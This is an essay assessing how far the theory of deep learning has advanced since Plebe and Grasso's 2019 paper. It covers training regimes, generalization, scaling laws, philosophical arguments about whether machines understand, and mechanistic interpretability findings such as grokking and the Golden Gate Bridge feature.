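By 2021, according to Simon and colleagues, researchers had found limits of this kind for networks of any depth. They had also found that very wide networks can learn in two different ways, depending on how the output is scaled. Suppose 10,000 units have to shift equally in the same direction to change the output by 1. If the network divides their sum by the square root of the width, which is 100, each unit has to shift by only 0.01. In the limit the units barely change and the network learns no new features, a regime theorists call "lazy". If the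 network divides by the full width, as in Mei, Montanari and Nguyen's work, each unit has to shift by 1 however wide the network is. Theorists call this regime "rich", because the units come to respond to new patterns in the data.

The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with 3. With a small output scale, the units grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. The error still fell when the output scale was 300 times larger, but the units hardly moved. The theory also gives rules for changing settings such as the learning rate as a network gets wider, so engineers can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one.

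Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped error curve with curvature $\lambda$, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a curvature of 15 gives a factor of $-0.5$ and the distance shrinks, while a curvature of 25 gives $-1.5$ and each step overshoots by more than the last. The boundary is at $\lambda = 2/\eta$, here 20. In a 2021 experiment, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when each step uses the whole training set, the largest curvature of typical networks rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it, though one might expect successful training to stay well below. Theorists can now explain in some detail why the curvature stops rising, but they don't yet have a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

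It is therefore no longer fair to say that the theory of training covers only "very limited classes" of network. But most of this theory concerns infinitely large networks. Applying it to real ones depends on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one. They acknowledge that nobody has proved this hypothesis or even stated it precisely.

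### Why the result works on new data

Plebe and Grasso don't cite an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Oriol Vinyals (2017) that made generalization look especially puzzling. Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labeled a truck. Standard convolutional networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training image. They did no better than chance on new images, because the random labels had no relation to what the images showed.

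Classical theory limits the gap between training error and test error by measuring how flexible a family of functions is. One common measure uses random labels directly. Give each of $n$ examples a label $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin, find the function $h$ in the family that agrees with the labels best, and average over many sets of tosses:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

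Scores range from near 0 for a rigid family to 1 for a family that can fit any labels. At 1, the theory gives no guarantee about performance on new data. The networks Zhang and colleagues trained scored 1, yet the same designs generalized well when trained on the true labels. The family of functions was the same whatever the labels, so its flexibility can't explain the difference in generalization.

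The precautions that Krizhevsky and colleagues took against memorisation don't explain why networks do well on new images either. One of Zhang's networks classified 89% of new images correctly when trained with altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, and 86% when trained without either. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For their photographs, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is about 103,000 weights, and their network had 1.6 million. It could easily have memorised the training set, yet training on real labels produced a network that also classified most new images correctly.

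Part of the answer may be the order in which networks learn. Consider the simplest possible deep network, two weights $a$ and $b$ in a row with no nonlinear function, learning to multiply its input by $s$. If the weights start equal, their product $u = ab$ changes during training as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u).$$

Starting from $u = 0.001$, the network is halfway to a target of $s = 4$ at time 1.0, halfway to $s = 1$ at 3.5, and halfway to $s = 0.1$ only at 23. A single weight would reach the halfway point at about the same time for all three. Depth therefore makes a network learn strong patterns long before weak ones. If the weak ones are mostly noise, the network can learn the signal before it starts to memorise. Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions first. But the exact solutions are for linear networks, which can't compute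 XOR.

Theorists can now accurately predict the error of lazy networks on new data. But these predictions tend to overstate how many examples an ordinary network needs, because lazy networks learn no features. Huang and Deng still write that classical learning theory often fails to explain how networks with very many weights behave in practice. Plebe and Grasso's verdict is less outdated on this question than on the other two.

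### Scaling laws and the present state of the theory

Simon and colleagues call present understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, but they are optimistic. They expect a theory that resembles mechanics in physics and predicts averages over a whole network rather than individual weights. They also expect it to support mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks. This will not satisfy anyone who wants guarantees that cover every case, but Zhang's experiment is a good reason to think that such guarantees were the wrong thing to ask for.

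Their best-known evidence is the scaling laws. Within one family of network designs, the error on new text falls predictably as computing power $C$ grows, roughly as

$$L = kC^{-\alpha}.$$

The error $L$, or "loss", is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. With $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the last, so if computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

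The loss began to fall faster in 2026. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

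This doesn't refute the scaling laws, because they describe what happens when a developer enlarges a model and keeps the recipe the same, and in practice recipes change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with published recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI's sudden jump came simply from applying two years of research at once, after the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. That would fit the flat stretch before the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but adds that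 the test sample is small and that a change in how the models split up text may have distorted the earlier figures.

The flat stretch also matters because OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that to later stages of training, which this loss doesn't measure. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, says the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But nobody can yet derive the exponent $\alpha$ for realistic networks from their data and design, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

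## Does the paper bear on whether machines understand?

Plebe and Grasso's conclusion is about people's understanding of deep learning, so it has little direct bearing on whether networks understand anything. The word "understand" is used in separate debates about whether people understand why deep learning works, whether a trained network can help people understand the world, and whether the network itself understands what it processes. Our ignorance of why deep learning works doesn't settle the other two debates, and finding out why wouldn't settle them either.

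### Learning from a network

People can learn about the world from a network without knowing why its training worked. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe, who works at an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith describe a network that found a correlation between patterns in the retina and risk factors for heart disease. This correlation gives doctors something new to investigate.

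Conversely, people can understand the training completely and learn nothing from the result. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 have tobacco-stained fingers, and that 10 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900 have lung cancer. Training a single linear unit with one input (1 for stained fingers, 0 for clean ones) and a constant term will produce a weight of 0.09 and a constant of 0.01, which give the correct cancer rate for both groups. Mathematicians can explain every step of this training, but anyone who treated the weight as an explanation of cancer would wrongly expect hand-washing to prevent it.

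In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether scientists who choose opaque models over simple ones are giving up understanding for some other benefit, or whether philosophers are wrong about why simple models provide it. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, finds that networks rarely meet the conditions for giving people explanatory understanding. The network has to contain an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does, so they can't commit to the explanation or use it. But Beisbart accepts that scientists can use a network to find information that helps explain something, as a doctor might with the retina result.

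### Explaining a network and crediting it with understanding

Nobody has a full account of how the brain learns, yet people understand sentences. So the lack of a theory of deep learning is not evidence that deep networks understand nothing.

A theory of why deep learning works also wouldn't show that machines understand. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each remark in a giant table of every possible exchange. We know exactly why this machine works, and that is why most people deny that it understands anything.

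Knowing that developers first train chatbots to predict the next word or part of a word doesn't give us a similar explanation of them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the assumption that it does the "redescription fallacy". Developers train the models further for other purposes, and in any case the goal of training doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people do more than reproduce. Theory can still be relevant, because mathematicians can prove that some computations are beyond a given network design, as Millière and Buckner note. If a kind of understanding required one of those computations, such a proof would rule it out for that design.

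### How other writers have used the paper

Segessenmann and colleagues cite Plebe and Grasso only on the gap in theory, alongside several other works, including Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment. They add that, as a result, engineers have to find working designs largely by trial and error, which some people call "alchemy". They also warn against confusing human intelligence with computation, but they don't base this warning on the 2019 paper.

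In April 2026 the University of Messina's record of the paper listed 39 citations in Scopus and 25 in ISI, two databases of academic publications. Nobody seems to have published a sustained reply. This may be because many specialists already agreed with the paper's main claim, so later writers could cite the paper in passing without defending the claim.

### Do networks learn only surface patterns?

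Plebe and Grasso's bibliography includes two papers whose authors do deny that deep networks understand what they process. One is *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), in which the psychologist Gary Marcus points out that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not the depth of its concepts. He gives the example of a network that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. A widely shared video credited the network with realising that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. But when researchers moved the paddle slightly or added a wall in the middle of the screen, a more advanced system failed. Marcus concludes that such systems have no concept of a wall and have only learned what to do in very particular circumstances.

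Tests of reading gave similar results. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to passages, the average accuracy of 16 models on questions about those passages fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also argues that networks treat a sentence as a string of words, although sentences have phrases nested inside other phrases. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the teenager set the record, even though "the Atlantic" is closer to the verb.

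Marcus argues that networks can generally interpolate between examples like those in their training data but often can't extrapolate beyond them. The training rule shows how this can happen. Suppose we train a network with no hidden layer to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, so the last digit is always 0. A weight whose input is always 0 has a gradient of 0, so the weights on the last digit never change. If we then enter 1111, the network will probably output 1110, whereas a person would have guessed that the task was to copy the number.

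But this failure depends on the network's design. A network that applies the same small filter to every digit, as a convolutional network does, learns to copy from the first three digits and copies the last one correctly too. So Marcus's examples are weak evidence about networks in general, though they are good evidence about particular ones.

Much of the point about sentence structure no longer holds for later language models. Millière and Buckner discuss tests with sentences that begin "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Modern models are sensitive to this kind of structure. To test whether they had just learned a shortcut from similar sentences, one group trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still produced the right form of the verb when many words came in between. Another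 group erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model then made more verb errors, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

Marcus is still right that networks need a lot of data, since language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. He also wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition. His example was "schmister", an invented word for a sister aged between 10 and 21, but a chatbot today can use such a word as soon as someone has defined it.

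Marcus was wrong to suspect that deep learning was approaching a wall. Leading models have since matched or beaten people on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics. But high scores alone don't show that a model understands a subject, because it can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Millière and Buckner point out that superficial changes to a task can still make a model's performance collapse. They add that a failure doesn't always show a lack of competence either, since something unrelated to the ability may have caused it.

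### Context and meaning

Landgrebe and Smith make a more sweeping objection than Marcus. They say translation networks have "no knowledge of anything at all" and only imitate the human translations in their training data. In January 2019 they gave Google Translate a German sentence meaning "We ordered Mehl to run", where Mehl is a soldier's surname. *Mehl* also means "flour" in German, and the program's translation had someone ordering flour to run.

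Landgrebe and Smith give another example, of a type that has become a standard test. In "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", "it" refers to the mouse, but if the last word is "quick", "it" refers to the cat. A reader needs to know something about catching to work this out. They argue that networks can't do this because turning each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers discards its context.

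This misdescribes the transformer, the network design they were discussing. A transformer gives each word or part of a word its own list of numbers, and then repeatedly updates each list using the others. This step is called attention. In simplified form, the update for word $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from word $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. The network works out these weights afresh for every sentence. When the last word is "slow", a well-trained translation network might give "mouse" a weight of 0.6 and "cat" a weight of 0.1 in its update for "it", and reverse them when the last word is "quick". Nothing guarantees that training will find good weights, and the flour mistake was real. But the design was made to preserve the kind of context that Landgrebe and Smith say it throws away.

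Landgrebe and Smith's remedy was to combine networks with formal logic and ontologies, which are hand-built catalogues of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A program would translate a customer's letter into logical formulas and draw conclusions from them. They intended such systems for particular domains, such as insurance claims. Chatbots now handle a much wider range of language without a hand-built ontology, but logic has an advantage where a business needs exact answers. Landgrebe and Smith also complained that a network doesn't alert its user when it fails, which remains a serious problem.

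Some of the disagreement comes from Plebe and Grasso's definition of meaning as the relevance to action and thought that humans attribute to what they sense. On this definition, even if a network translated perfectly, only its human readers would give the translation meaning. Better translations can therefore refute their predictions about what networks will be able to do, but not their claim that networks lack meaning.

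Landgrebe and Smith later wrote a book arguing that machines will never master human language. In his review, Jonathan Simon (2023) explains their argument that software can't copy the human mind because the brain and nervous system form a complex dynamical system, and no set of algorithms can model such a system accurately enough. Even if this is true, it leaves open whether a machine could understand language without copying a brain. Deep networks already recognise objects and translate text using a learning method very unlike the brain's.

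### Plebe's later position

Plebe has since sided with deep learning's defenders. In *Do Machines Really Understand Meaning? (Again)*, Perconti and Plebe (2023) say that critics of deep learning are repeating decades-old arguments. They think these arguments have returned because of the new systems' social impact, not for scientific reasons, and that the arguments fail when applied to the way deep networks now handle meaning.

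Plebe (2023) retells the most famous of the old arguments, John Searle's Chinese room, in *Inquietudini e misteri della mente artificiale*. Searle sits in a closed room with a manual. Someone passes in a sheet of Chinese writing. Searle finds the same text on a left-hand page of the manual, copies the right-hand page, and passes the copy back. The exchanges are perfect conversations in Chinese, but Searle doesn't know a word of the language. Plebe also gives Daniel Dennett's reply that the manual is impossible because a conversation can go in endlessly many directions, so the story misleads people by having them imagine something that could not exist.

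Dennett's reply works against a manual of ready-made answers, but language models are not much like one. They memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only so much, and they also produce new text. However, Searle could replace the manual with a list of a network's weights, do the multiplication by hand, and still not know Chinese. Defenders of machine understanding usually reply that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. Building better networks can't settle this disagreement, because Searle's story already assumes perfect conversation. Perconti and Plebe's case is therefore weak if they think the success of newer systems defeats this particular argument.

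*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) contains a recent version of the objection. It argues that people judge truth using both evidence about reality and their own preferences and private beliefs, and that "mechanical minds" have neither, so they can only mimic such judgements. Perconti and Plebe are right that this resembles Searle's argument, but an argument can be correct even if it is old or people revive it for social reasons.

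A better reply is to examine the premises. A model that looks at photographs, or runs a program and reads the error message, receives evidence about something besides text. It is harder to say whether a model has preferences. Developers train chatbots to favour some kinds of answer over others, but anyone who doubts that chatbots understand will probably also doubt that this training gives them real preferences. The objection is too strong as stated, but Perconti and Plebe have not shown that machines understand. Bianchini (2025), in *Evaluating and measuring intelligence in Neural Language Models*, takes a middle position, writing that language models don't understand the content of their outputs but that just denying them intelligence is too simplistic.

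Plebe's article on the Chinese room also shows that someone can accept the 2019 conclusion and still think highly of machines. In it, Plebe writes that AI has come disturbingly close to the human mind and that nobody can explain how, which is odd given that people design and build it.

In 2012 Plebe and Perconti rejected the philosophical objections to human-like AI, but they doubted that achieving it would lead to a "singularity" in which machines rapidly surpass people, because recent history seemed to show diminishing returns. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that diminishing returns don't fit evolution, which did not take a hundred times as long to get from Australopithecus to humans as from the first brains to Australopithecus. The "unexpected rise" that Plebe and Grasso described in 2019 counts against expecting a slowdown in AI, though it does not amount to a singularity.

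### Evidence from inside the networks

Mechanistic interpretability can reveal more about how a network works than its answers do. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. They look for three kinds of connection inside language models: concepts, facts about the world, and general principles.

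Their main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the input mentioned the bridge, in any of several languages, or included a picture of it. Other bridges produced only a weak response. When the researchers fixed this activity at ten times its normal maximum, the model's reply to a question about its physical form was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The pattern therefore also affects what the model writes. Facts come next, when a model links such patterns, as in connecting Michael Jordan with basketball.

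The clearest example of a general principle comes from a small network that learned to add numbers "modulo 113", meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on only some of them. At first it memorised the answers. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the other sums right too, a change that researchers call "grokking". Neel Nanda and colleagues took the network apart in 2023 and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle, using rules such as

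$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b.$$

A clock works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network had replaced a long list of answers with one method that produces all of them.

This discovery explains why the network gets new sums right, but not why training went on to produce the circle method when the memorised answers already fitted the training data perfectly. Plebe and Grasso wanted a theory to answer that kind of question.

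If understanding means grasping connections, it is reasonable to call the circle method a limited understanding of modular addition. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness will not be persuaded by any finding of this sort. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that sophisticated methods exist alongside memorised fragments and crude shortcuts in the same model. This would help explain why a model can solve a hard problem and then fail on a slightly altered version. It also means that whether a model understands can differ from one task to the next.

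Researchers disagree about how far these findings can be extended to a whole model. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that, of the networks studied by researchers at the Alignment Research Center, the largest they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

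Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, which has proven difficult, and now concentrates on safety research that can produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what they write. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

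Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. Many researchers believe that networks store more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units, so that a single unit seems to represent several unrelated concepts. A large layer can do this because it has room for a huge number of nearly independent patterns. With 10,000 units, two random patterns typically overlap by only about 1%. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people misread the early evidence for this theory. In an older image network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the units in the last layer. After ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them. Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most units even in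 models with trillions of parameters.

Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because they set different standards. A researcher may know what every unit responds to and still not know why the units together produce a particular answer. A partial account is enough to show that a model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and uses it, but it can't rule out that the model relies mostly on shortcuts on other subjects.
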